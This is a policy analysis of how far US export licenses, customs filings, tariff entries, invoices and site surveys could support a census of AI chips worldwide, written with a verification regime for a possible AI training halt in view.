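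The newest figures by country come from Epoch's data on chip imports, published in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China and the other 18 percent elsewhere. If those shares applied to a stock of 55 million H100-equivalents, about 40 million would be in the United States, 5 or 6 million in China and 10 million in other countries. It is a coincidence that the American share is so close to the 71 percent that the five big companies own, since those companies have data centers abroad and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

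The Chinese figure fits Epoch's other estimates reasonably well. Legal purchases from Nvidia and the output of Chinese designers come to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Smuggling adds between 300,000 and 1.6 million. The total is 7 to 14 percent of a world stock of 20 million.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent intervals for most of its estimates. These intervals typically span a factor of two, or about 1.5 times in either direction. Some of the errors behind them are much larger than others.

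| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Packaging yield | About 4 percent between the low and high assumptions for older CoWoS |
| Packaging capacity in 2025 | 7 percent either way |
| Average price of a B200 | 12 percent either way |
| Unsold H200s and H20s | 1.3 to 1.4 million chips, or about 0.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Number of TPUs in one quarter (early 2026) | About 40 percent either way |
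| Number of Trainium2 chips | First estimate 1.8 times the company's later figure |
| Designers that Epoch leaves out | Probably under 10 percent of the world stock |
| Measure of computing power | A factor of 1.8 in one year's growth |

Yield matters far more when the estimate of chip numbers is based on a count of silicon wafers. Usually 50 to 85 percent of the processor dies on an advanced wafer work, so the choice of yield alone can change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

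Amazon's Trainium2 shows how wrong a careful estimate of custom chips can be. In January 2026, Epoch estimated the total at 2.5 million. It had good evidence of about a million in two large data centers and inferred what share of the total these represented. A month later, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Governments planning a halt could reduce this kind of error with little effort by requiring the handful of large designers to report how many chips they have shipped. They could then use estimates like Epoch's to check those reports.

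Even with better sales figures, a total in H100-equivalents would depend on how chips are compared. Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, which makes a seventh-generation TPU worth 2.3 H100s and a Trainium2 about two-thirds of one. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory and networking. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The 8-bit measure suits a limit on training runs, because the proposals define that limit in operations. If a halt also restricted running existing models, for example to automate AI research, the measure would understate the growth in relevant capacity.

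## What license and customs records say about a shipment

License files and customs filings name a recipient, so unlike estimates of the world's chip stock, they can show, up to a point, where a particular chip went.

Suppose a server maker in California agrees in December 2026 to sell 10,000 Nvidia H200s to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. The chips will ship in 1,250 eight-chip servers priced at $320,000 each, and the buyer plans to install them at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The buyer is Malaysian and has no foreign parent. A sale like this has required a license since November 19, 2026.

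### The license application

BIS takes applications through an online system called SNAP-R. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR that covers applications, only someone in the United States may apply to export goods from there, though foreign companies may apply for reexport licenses. The main fields might look like this for the example order:

| Field | Entry | Difficulty for a census |
|---|---|---|
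| Parties | Seller, buyer, freight forwarder in Singapore, end user, with addresses | The buyer's address may be an office |
| Item | H200 servers, ECCN 4A090 | Some AI servers have other codes |
| Quantity | 1,250 | These are servers, not chips |
| Value | $400 million | The price covers the whole server |
| End use | Commercial cloud computing | This is only a plan |
| Total TPP | 158,320,000 | The applicant may miscalculate |

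The TPP entry is the most useful of these for counting chips because it shows how many are in each server. Dividing the total of 158,320,000 by 1,250 servers gives 126,656 per server, which is eight times the H200's TPP of 15,832. The same calculation can also reveal when an applicant has mistakenly used the datasheet's speed "with sparsity", since that would double the total and imply sixteen chips in an eight-chip server.

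A search for item codes 3A090 and 4A090 would miss AI hardware that BIS classifies under other codes because it also has another controlled feature, such as encryption. Those other codes end in ".z". CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, which reproduces the regulations as of August 2026, lists seven of them in its instructions for AI chips, including 4A003.z and 5A992.z.

Applicants must disclose the names and addresses of all parties, and BIS treats a license obtained without this disclosure as void. But none of those addresses has to be the data center's. An applicant for nuclear goods must give the location of any site where the buyer will use them, if known, but the instructions on purchase orders and TPP for AI chips don't require this. The file on the example order could therefore list an office tower in Kuala Lumpur as the address for all 10,000 chips. If the seller knows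 that the buyer will send the chips on to a second country that needs its own approval, the seller must name that country in a separate block for additional information.

The November 2026 rule leaves some doubt about which fields future files will contain. BIS collects the parties, item, quantity, value and end use for all kinds of goods, and those fields do not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. But the paragraph on TPP also tells applicants how to handle national TPP allocations, which were part of that rule. BIS has now rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and amended Part 748 at the same time, though Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as removing most but not all of the old one. Anyone working with applications filed after November 19 should check that the TPP total and the purchase order are included before relying on them.

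If the TPP total were missing, an analyst could recalculate it from the model and the number of chips. A missing purchase order would be a bigger problem, because the order ties the requested quantity to something a customer has agreed to buy. The general instructions are loose in places. Someone reexporting foreign-made products that contain controlled parts can enter "Various" as the consignee and "Unknown" as the quantity, which would make the file nearly useless for counting chips.

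### Approved and delivered quantities

A license for the example order would allow the seller to send up to 10,000 chips but would not require it to send any. Licenses are generally valid for four years, and an exporter can split the licensed quantity into several shipments over that period. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in calendar 2025. At that pace, the seller would get an answer to a December 1 application around February 1, 2027, and, if approved, could ship until early 2031.

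Suppose the seller ships 4,000 chips in March 2027 and 3,000 in September, and then the buyer cancels the rest. In June, a census based on license files would count 10,000 chips in Malaysia, when only 4,000 had arrived. At the end of the year, the count would still be 3,000 too high.

Adding up several licenses can make the overcount worse. The purchase order may be conditional on approval, so two sellers competing for the same customer could each get a license for 10,000 chips when the customer wants only 10,000 in total. If the Malaysian company later gets a license to send its servers to Indonesia, the same chips will be in two files. An analyst would have to match the files by buyer, model and date before adding them.

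Under the EAR's rules on shipping tolerances, an exporter licensed to ship a given number of units may not ship more than that, although their total value may exceed the licensed value by up to 25 percent. A census should therefore record the licensed quantity as an upper limit and leave the delivered quantity blank until there is evidence of a shipment.

The number of licenses is an even worse guide to the number of chips. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, but these covered every kind of controlled item and were not necessarily all granted. Applications for AI chips may be a small part of the total. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year, or 0.3 percent of the 2025 total, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China. Any one of those applications could cover tens of thousands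 of chips.

### The filing at the border

When the first 4,000 chips leave California, the exporter or its agent files Electronic Export Information through the Automated Export System, which serves the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection. The filing lists the sender, consignee, destination country, port, date, commodity code, quantity and value. For a licensed shipment of AI chips, it also includes the ECCN and the license number.

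Customs filings give the date and quantity of each shipment, which the license file lacks. An analyst can use the license number to compare shipments with the approved total of 10,000 chips and find that 4,000 shipped in March, 3,000 shipped in September, and 3,000 never shipped. The two records work best together, because the March filing may list only "500" servers, and the analyst would need the license file to learn that each server holds eight chips. Searching by commodity code alone would not work well, because the codes group AI servers with ordinary computers.

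A filing is only the exporter's own statement, and the exporter could lie. BIS's annual report lists a conviction for false export filings that helped a ring smuggle stolen vehicles. BIS estimates that a filing takes three minutes to complete and a license application about half an hour.

Suppose the seller fills the same order from a factory in Taiwan. The sale still needs a license, because US jurisdiction over the chips continues abroad and BIS treats an export from a third country as a reexport. But no US customs filing is required, because the filing applies to goods leaving the United States and these servers never enter the country. Servers flown directly from a factory in Mexico to Kuala Lumpur don't require a filing either. If they first went to a warehouse in Texas and left from there, the exporter would have to file.

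For a direct shipment from Taiwan, the US record may end when BIS approves the license, unless the license requires later reports. Taiwanese and Malaysian customs would have their own declarations, but US officials would have to request them and match them to the license without a US license number. Because most servers are assembled outside the United States, this gap in US records is probably a larger problem for a chip census than false filings are.

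### When a sale needed a license

License files cover only sales that needed a license at the time. The table shows how the main requirements changed, and its last column applies each one to the example order. The controls have covered servers as well as loose chips from the start. The October 2022 rule included computers containing the chips, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

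| Date | Destinations needing a license | Buyers needing one in other countries | Example order |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China (Macau from January 2023) | None on grounds of headquarters | No license |
| October 2023 | Macau and most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | No license |
| April 2025, for the H20 and similar chips | Macau and D:5 countries | The same companies | No license |
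| January 2026 | No new destinations, but easier review for H200-class exports to China and Macau | The same companies, with denial presumed | No license |
| November 2026 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau, and five added countries | The same companies, plus data centers that supply them with over 12,000,000 TPP | License required |

Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns for the United States. In 2023 they included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the sales in the table do not appear in the files because of license exceptions and other exclusions. The H20 requirement is easy to overlook because BIS imposed it by notifying Nvidia directly.

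The period from January 2025 to November 2026 is harder to interpret than the table suggests. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, but BIS didn't enforce it, and companies were unsure which of the older provisions still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needed a license wherever it was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month enforcement gap before then, in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, though Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has no license on file for those months, the subsidiary may have bought no chips, or its supplier may have thought it didn't need to apply.

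### H200 exports to China

The January 2026 rule produces an unusually full record of each sale. It allows case-by-case review of chips going to users in China or Macau if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well under the TPP limit, AMD's MI325X is just under it at about 20,900, and Nvidia's B200 is well over it. Applicants who cannot meet the rule's conditions still face a presumption of denial.

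BIS requires the following from the applicant, among other things:

- The number of units of that model already shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States.
- Evidence that total exports of the model to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed 50 percent of those US shipments.
- Evidence that the sale will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for US users.
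- A description of the buyer's physical security and of how it screens its own customers.
- A list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed countries, or whose parent companies are.
- Confirmation that an independent US laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves.

If Nvidia reported having shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, BIS would have a figure for domestic sales of that model as of a specific date, which ordinary license applications do not provide. The figure would leave out government buyers and would not show which companies had the chips, but census-takers could use it to check Nvidia's sales records.

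The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a representative sample from each batch, so its certificate is good evidence of the type of chip but weaker evidence of the quantity. None of the certifications requires serial numbers. Even so, a certificate for each shipment provides some record of what was actually exported under a license.

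The favorable review policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to reexports from Taiwan to China. To qualify for favorable review, an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States, go through testing and leave again. The exporter must then make a customs filing that a direct shipment from Taiwan would not have required. An analyst could therefore compare a license, a test certificate and a customs filing for the same batch, which is not usually possible.

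Actual deliveries have been much smaller than the licenses allowed. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s to reach China under the policy in August 2026, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. It is unclear where those chips could have gone, since the January rule presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries. Hong Kong is one possibility, because US export rules treat it as part of China.

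A week after those first deliveries, Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of chips there in the quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17 that shipments had stopped. Nvidia also left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

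Assuming a price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would have bought about 70,000 to 96,000 chips. Two companies with full allowances would have had licenses for 200,000. Counting chips from the license files alone would have given at least twice the true number, and the unused part of those licenses could stay on file for years after Nvidia stopped shipping.

### The November 2026 requirements

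The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a license, which is why the example order appears in the files. BIS chose these five because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. Buyers whose ultimate parent is in the United States do not need a license if the supplier reports the sale.

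The requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. Suppose another Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024, when it didn't need a license, and now wants to sell them to a neighboring company. That sale would need a license, so the chips would appear in BIS's files for the first time. If the company keeps the chips, they will remain absent from those files. Shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive without a license under certain conditions, for up to 30 days.

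The second new requirement applies to chips going to a data center in any foreign country if the supplier knows the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Before this, renting out computing power needed no license. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion BIS issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

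The threshold equals about 758 H100s or H200s, or about 330 B200s. On the optimistic assumptions used earlier for training runs, 758 H100s could perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations behind DeepSeek-V3 in about 46 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than four years. A site just below the threshold therefore couldn't quickly repeat a recent frontier run, but it could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty without needing a license under this rule.

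Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Operators therefore cannot avoid it simply by dividing a job among connected sites. However, three unlinked data centers could each supply a Chinese company with 11,000,000 TPP, or about 2,080 H100s in total, without any of them crossing the threshold.

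The most valuable part of this control for a census may be that it covers chips already installed. If a data center in Johor starts selling large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company in 2028, its operator will need a license then, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Sites that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS should therefore receive applications that describe working data centers and their customers, which are more useful for a census than applications that describe planned shipments.

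That group will not include every large site serving Chinese companies, because the requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. An operator could run such systems on thousands of chips for a Chinese social media company without needing a license from BIS for the service. If it later used the same chips to train a language model for that company, it would need a license, but BIS might not know to ask about it.

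## Chips exported without a license

If Epoch AI's import shares still hold, buyers outside the United States and China have about 10 million H100-equivalents. Most of those chips probably went abroad without anyone applying for a license, usually because the seller didn't need one for that country or buyer at the time. During a disputed period in 2025 and 2026, some companies may also have believed that a license requirement had lapsed.

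### Sales before the controls

Nvidia could sell A100s to Chinese companies without a license until August 26, 2022, A800s and H800s until the October 2023 rule, and H20s until April 2025. Chips already sold kept working after the rules changed, and BIS did not require their owners to register them.

Whether an old sale needed a license depends partly on when the requirement began to apply to that particular seller. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government had told it on August 26, 2022 that A100s and H100s for China needed a license, effective immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the requirement to other sellers that October. The October 2023 rule generally took effect on November 17, according to BIS. The H20 requirement, like the first one for the A100, began with a notice to Nvidia.

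Epoch's estimates give a rough upper limit on how many of these chips went to China. Epoch estimates that China bought legally or made 1.1 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Huawei shipped 132,000 of them in the last quarter alone, so Nvidia supplied less than 970,000. Some of those may be H20s that Nvidia sold under license after August 2025, but Epoch's count starts in 2022, so it also omits any A100s that Chinese companies bought earlier.

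The number of physical chips could be much larger than the number of H100-equivalents. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit computing power, so 100,000 H100-equivalents of H20s would be roughly 670,000 chips. Inspectors would have far more servers to find than if the chips were H100s.

AI chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) began to require a US license in November 2023, when few of today's chips existed. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year to reach Epoch's total, companies had bought about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, or 3 percent of the current stock. Even if Gulf buyers had a tenth of those, which seems high, they would have had only 180,000.

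Southeast Asia is a much larger omission. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia needed no license until November 19, 2026. By then, sellers had delivered nearly all of the computing power there today, so BIS's new files for these countries start with almost no records.

### Countries where most buyers need no license

A company in France, Japan or Taiwan can generally buy AI chips without a license unless its ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026. However, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* confirmed that BIS was applying it only to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions, and to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country.

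The license files for a country like France are therefore misleading as well as incomplete. They cover mainly Chinese-owned buyers, so an analyst who treated them as a representative sample of French data centers would wrongly conclude that Chinese companies own nearly all of the country's AI chips.

Chips are even harder to track in Taiwan. If a Taiwanese cloud company buys servers assembled in Taiwan, the finished machines may never cross a border. The purchase needs no license and produces no US or Taiwanese customs declaration for the servers. The seller's invoice might be the only record outside the buyer's books.

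These countries and Southeast Asia account for a large part of the 10 million H100-equivalents. Licensed sales to the Gulf and elsewhere account for some of the rest.

### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

Since November 2023, BIS has intended to require a license for chip exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, as it does for exports to the parent. It is disputed whether the regulations required one between May 2025 and May 2026.

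Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the license requirement was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6, which also held the new worldwide requirement. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A seller could then reason that section 744.23 no longer covered these chips and that BIS was not enforcing section 742.6.

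BIS rejected this reading on May 31, 2026. It said in guidance that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the promise of non-enforcement had never covered sales to them.

The best evidence for BIS's side is its January 2026 rule on H200 exports, issued more than four months before the guidance. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), said that BIS "maintains a presumption of denial" for such companies outside China, a policy that would make no sense if no license were required. The companies' best evidence is that BIS had received questions about whether it was still enforcing the requirement, but didn't issue guidance answering them until May 2026. BIS's reading of the law was probably correct from January 2026 at the latest, but a seller in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have been unsure.

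On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. On a strict reading, even the worldwide requirement might therefore have remained in force. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect the decision to have little practical effect, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

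Any gap was also shorter than the 18 months Tech Times gives. The guidance came just over a year after the May 2025 announcement, and less than 17 months after even the publication of the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

One reported case suggests how many chips could be involved. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which he calls a Chinese company. At $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 to 340,000 chips, more than twenty times the 13,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. Johnson does not date the deals, so some may fall outside the disputed period. Some of the chips may also have gone on to China.

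The dispute affects a chip census more through sellers' willingness to help than through the missing license files. A seller can safely hand over its invoices if the license rules had a gap, but otherwise they are evidence of a violation. A government that wants the numbers quickly might have to promise not to prosecute sellers for what the invoices show.

The guidance allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using, storing and servicing the chips until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide". BIS may therefore have no license application on file even for a large site that has been running openly since 2025.

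### The exemption for the United Arab Emirates

The UAE's license files cover a period that has mostly ended for its largest buyers. Since July 10, 2026, three groups there have been able to receive AI chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- The Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

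The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, but purchasers and intermediaries don't have to be. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license. They can also apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, about half the time BIS takes on average to decide on a license. One approval could cover any number of later deliveries.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says the two must become US companies by then or apply for authorization to keep their status. The approvals for government agencies and the eight US companies have no expiry date. If its approval lapses, G42 will need licenses for new deliveries, but BIS will not automatically get a record of the chips that arrived in the preceding nine months.

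BIS's list, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, is little help in finding chips. It has an address column for G42 and Core42, but both entries are marked only "reserved". The table of US companies has no address column.

BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. That figure covers all the goods affected, so it is of little use for estimating how many chips will go unrecorded.

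The rule keeps the five-year record-keeping requirement for shipments under licenses and license exceptions. It also requires customs filings for goods sent under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The government agencies and the eight US companies can now use that exception for other equipment, such as thermal cameras for data center security, but the chips don't need it because BIS has removed the license requirement for approved buyers. Chips shipped from the United States should still have an ordinary customs filing, but US records will have no filing for servers flown from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

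The exemption also does not override the EAR's separate controls on end uses and end users. Under the November 2026 rule, a G42 data center that supplied more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company would generally need a license even though G42 is on the list, and BIS would then learn about the site because of its customers.

### US-headquartered buyers in the five newly licensed countries

The November 2026 rule has an exception for US-headquartered buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it depends on a report. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must submit this report. In principle this is better than the UAE arrangement, because BIS should receive information about each qualifying sale, including sales of chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

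How much the reports will help depends on their contents. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary of the rule only that "certain reporting requirements" must be met, without listing the fields or the timetable. The rule also amends Part 743 of the EAR, which contains BIS's special reporting duties. The reports that this part already required in March 2026, under BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, vary widely in detail:

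| Subject of the report | When due | Recipient | Detail on the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sensitive goods sent under license exceptions | Twice a year | Country only | Item code and number of units |
| High-performance computers sent to certain countries | By the end of the month after export | Name and address | Model, quantity and serial numbers |
| Large unlicensed exports of thermal cameras to certain countries | Twice a year | Name and address | Model, quantity and serial numbers |
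| Advanced chips that foundries make for certain designers | Quarterly | Designer's name and address | Product name and quantity |

If a US cloud company owned the buyer of the 10,000 H200s in Kuala Lumpur, a report modeled on the first row would contain little more than "4A090, 1,250 units, Malaysia". If the supplier followed the second row instead, BIS would receive the end user's address and 1,250 serial numbers, which an inspector could check at the site. This would extend an existing practice, since BIS has collected serial numbers for some computers for years.

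Even the fuller report would describe only the delivery. If the cloud company moved the servers from Johor to Singapore six months later, the report would be out of date unless the move also had to be reported. The address might also belong to a company that doesn't run the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) describes the exception as applying when either the final recipient or the end user is US-headquartered, so a useful report would name both.

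### Invoices, retained records and customs data

For each of these routes, a census would have to rely on records that companies or other governments keep:

| Route | Rough size | Best remaining records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to China before controls | Under 970,000 H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025 | Invoices from Nvidia and server makers | The oldest may soon be gone |
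| Europe, Japan, Taiwan, and Southeast Asia before November 2026 | Most of about 10 million H100-equivalents | Invoices and local import data | Billing addresses may not match sites |
| Chinese subsidiaries, 2025–2026 | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips | Invoices and Malaysian permits | Sellers may fear prosecution |
| UAE exemption | Unknown | Invoices and some US customs filings | No list of sites |
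| US-headquartered buyers in five countries | Unknown | Suppliers' reports to BIS | Later moves may be missing |

Invoices are the most widely available records, but one invoice rarely shows the chips' whole route. Nvidia may bill a server maker in Taiwan, which bills a distributor in Singapore, which bills the company that runs a data center in Johor. An analyst would need all three invoices to place the chips in Johor, and would have to avoid counting the same chips three times.

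Companies also have to keep these records for only five years. They can destroy their papers for A100s sent to China in early August 2022 as early as August 2027, when the chips will still be running if they last six years. The papers for A800s and H800s will start to reach the limit soon afterward, and those for H20s sold in early 2025 will reach it in early 2030. A government that might want a census could now order companies to keep these files longer, at little cost, without deciding whether it would ever support a halt.

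US customs data are less useful for unlicensed shipments because an analyst has no license file in which to look up the total TPP. The analyst would have to work out how many chips each server holds from the invoice or the server model.

Malaysia has an additional record because its trade ministry has required permits since July 2025 for high-performance US AI chips that leave or pass through the country, according to EconoTimes. In November 2026, the ministry was checking whether chips that the company Speedmatrix had brought into Malaysia had later left lawfully. In nuclear accounting terms, these permits record removals but not the opening stock, so Malaysia could know that 2,000 chips had left a site without knowing whether 3,000 or 30,000 remained.

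### The thinnest files belong to the largest holders

The buyers that BIS trusts most tend to leave the fewest records. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, which together have 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, are all on the UAE list. All five can also use the exception for US-headquartered companies in countries where exports newly require a license, and they need no license in Europe and Japan.

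If a Malaysian start-up installed 800 chips in Johor, BIS would receive a license application with the parties' names, a purchase order and the total TPP. It would receive only what the supplier had to report if Amazon installed 50,000 chips there. Amazon's site could repeat a run of 10²⁶ operations in under a month, while the start-up would need at least four years.

The older reporting rules follow the same pattern. The reports on sensitive goods omit exports to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, including Japan and most of Europe, that coordinate their export controls. Foundries' quarterly reports can omit some sales to chip designers on BIS's approved list.

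The US government may find this gap easier to close than the one left by small buyers. US courts have jurisdiction over the five companies, so Congress or a regulator could require them to provide a full count.

But in a halt agreed with China, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe what those companies say. They would most want to verify the large American sites, which BIS has had the least reason to document.

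## Chips sold inside the United States

When a server maker in California sells H200s to a data center in Texas, it isn't exporting them, so it doesn't apply to BIS for a license or file anything at the border. BIS's controls on reexports and in-country transfers don't apply, because they cover only transactions abroad. Importing a server from Taiwan to Texas doesn't require a BIS license either.

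Foreign ownership of the buyer does not change whether a domestic sale needs a license. The license requirement for companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country covers chips going to, or changing hands in, foreign countries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Texas could take delivery of H200s without a license. The November 2026 rule does not change this, because it targets remote access through data centers "in third countries", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

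Chips sold inside the United States are the largest gap in its export files, because the country has roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, more than any other. A 1 percent error in the US count would be 400,000 H100-equivalents, about 30 times the 13,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations.

This gap can also hide chips that have left the country. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the network allegedly used straw buyers and US warehouses to pass some of the chips off as purchases by American customers. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million is about 5,300 chips. A supplier's records would show any chips sold this way as being in the United States.

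### Customs entries

An importer of servers from Taiwan or Mexico files an entry with US customs that includes their value and tariff code. AI servers and their circuit boards mostly come under three codes (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30), which also cover ordinary computers and parts. Imports worth $400 million under 8471.50 could be 1,250 H200 servers containing 10,000 AI chips, or 40,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each with no AI chips.

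These entries may be good enough for a national total, but they are poor evidence of where in the country the chips are. The importer may be a server maker whose office is far from the data center. A circuit board that arrives from Taiwan, goes to Mexico for assembly and comes back inside a server produces two entries. Goods can also sit in a bonded warehouse in the United States before anyone enters them for US use.

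A tariff introduced in January 2026 adds some detail. It puts a 25 percent duty on certain AI chips and the servers containing them, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) defines them by TPP and memory bandwidth. The limits are very narrow:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within the limits |
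|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

B200 servers fall outside the limits, so importers use the same code for them as for ordinary servers. The tariff therefore provides almost no information about the Blackwell chips that supply most of Nvidia's recent computing power.

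Tariff records are more useful for H200s. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States". H200s that enter the country on their way to China can incur it, according to the National Law Review, and the importer gets no refund when they leave. H200s that stay can enter duty-free under separate codes for data centers, repairs, research, startups and other uses. An analyst could therefore treat the taxed entries as mostly chips passing through and the exempt ones as additions to the US stock.

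The data center exemption applies to sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It saves the importer $80,000 on a $320,000 server, which gives importers an incentive to claim it falsely. Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* explains that the duty depends on the use declared at entry and on whether the importer can support the claim. The customs guidance does not specify what proof is enough or instruct the importer to name the data center. In Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a customs broker's form for single shipments, the importer describes the goods and acknowledges its legal responsibilities.

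The Commerce Department can add end-use certifications by publishing a notice, according to EY (2026). If it required a site address and a chip count on each certificate, customs would have a record of where every exempt H200 was supposed to go. To cover Blackwell chips, the department would also have to widen the technical limits.

### Accounts, permits and power connections

Listed companies publish their capital spending, but the figure covers land, buildings and equipment, often worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment: $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. On that estimate, a company that has spent $12 billion may have finished a one-gigawatt building but installed no chips.

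Companies' accounts also overlap. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the facility, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. All three have reason to mention those chips to investors, so an analyst who added up their statements could count each chip three times.

Utilities and grid operators keep records of requests for power connections, and local governments keep records of building and environmental permits. These records can reveal a data center site years before any chips arrive. Air quality permits are especially informative because most data centers have backup diesel generators, and the permit applications list their number and capacity. Some applications also include blueprints.

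These records don't give chip counts, and the plans in them can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A developer may request power in several places and build in only one, which inflates the total power requested. Requests can also understate demand, because a site with its own gas turbines needs less power from the grid than its chips consume. Backup generators are an uncertain guide too, because some of the largest sites have far less backup capacity than their peak demand. Local governments also differ in what they publish, so two similar data centers may have very different public records.

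### Surveys using satellite images

Epoch AI combines these records with satellite images in a public survey of 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch estimates that these sites accounted for 46 percent of the world's working AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison had put the figure at 15 percent. Even if every chip in the survey were in the United States, the survey would omit about a third of US computing power.

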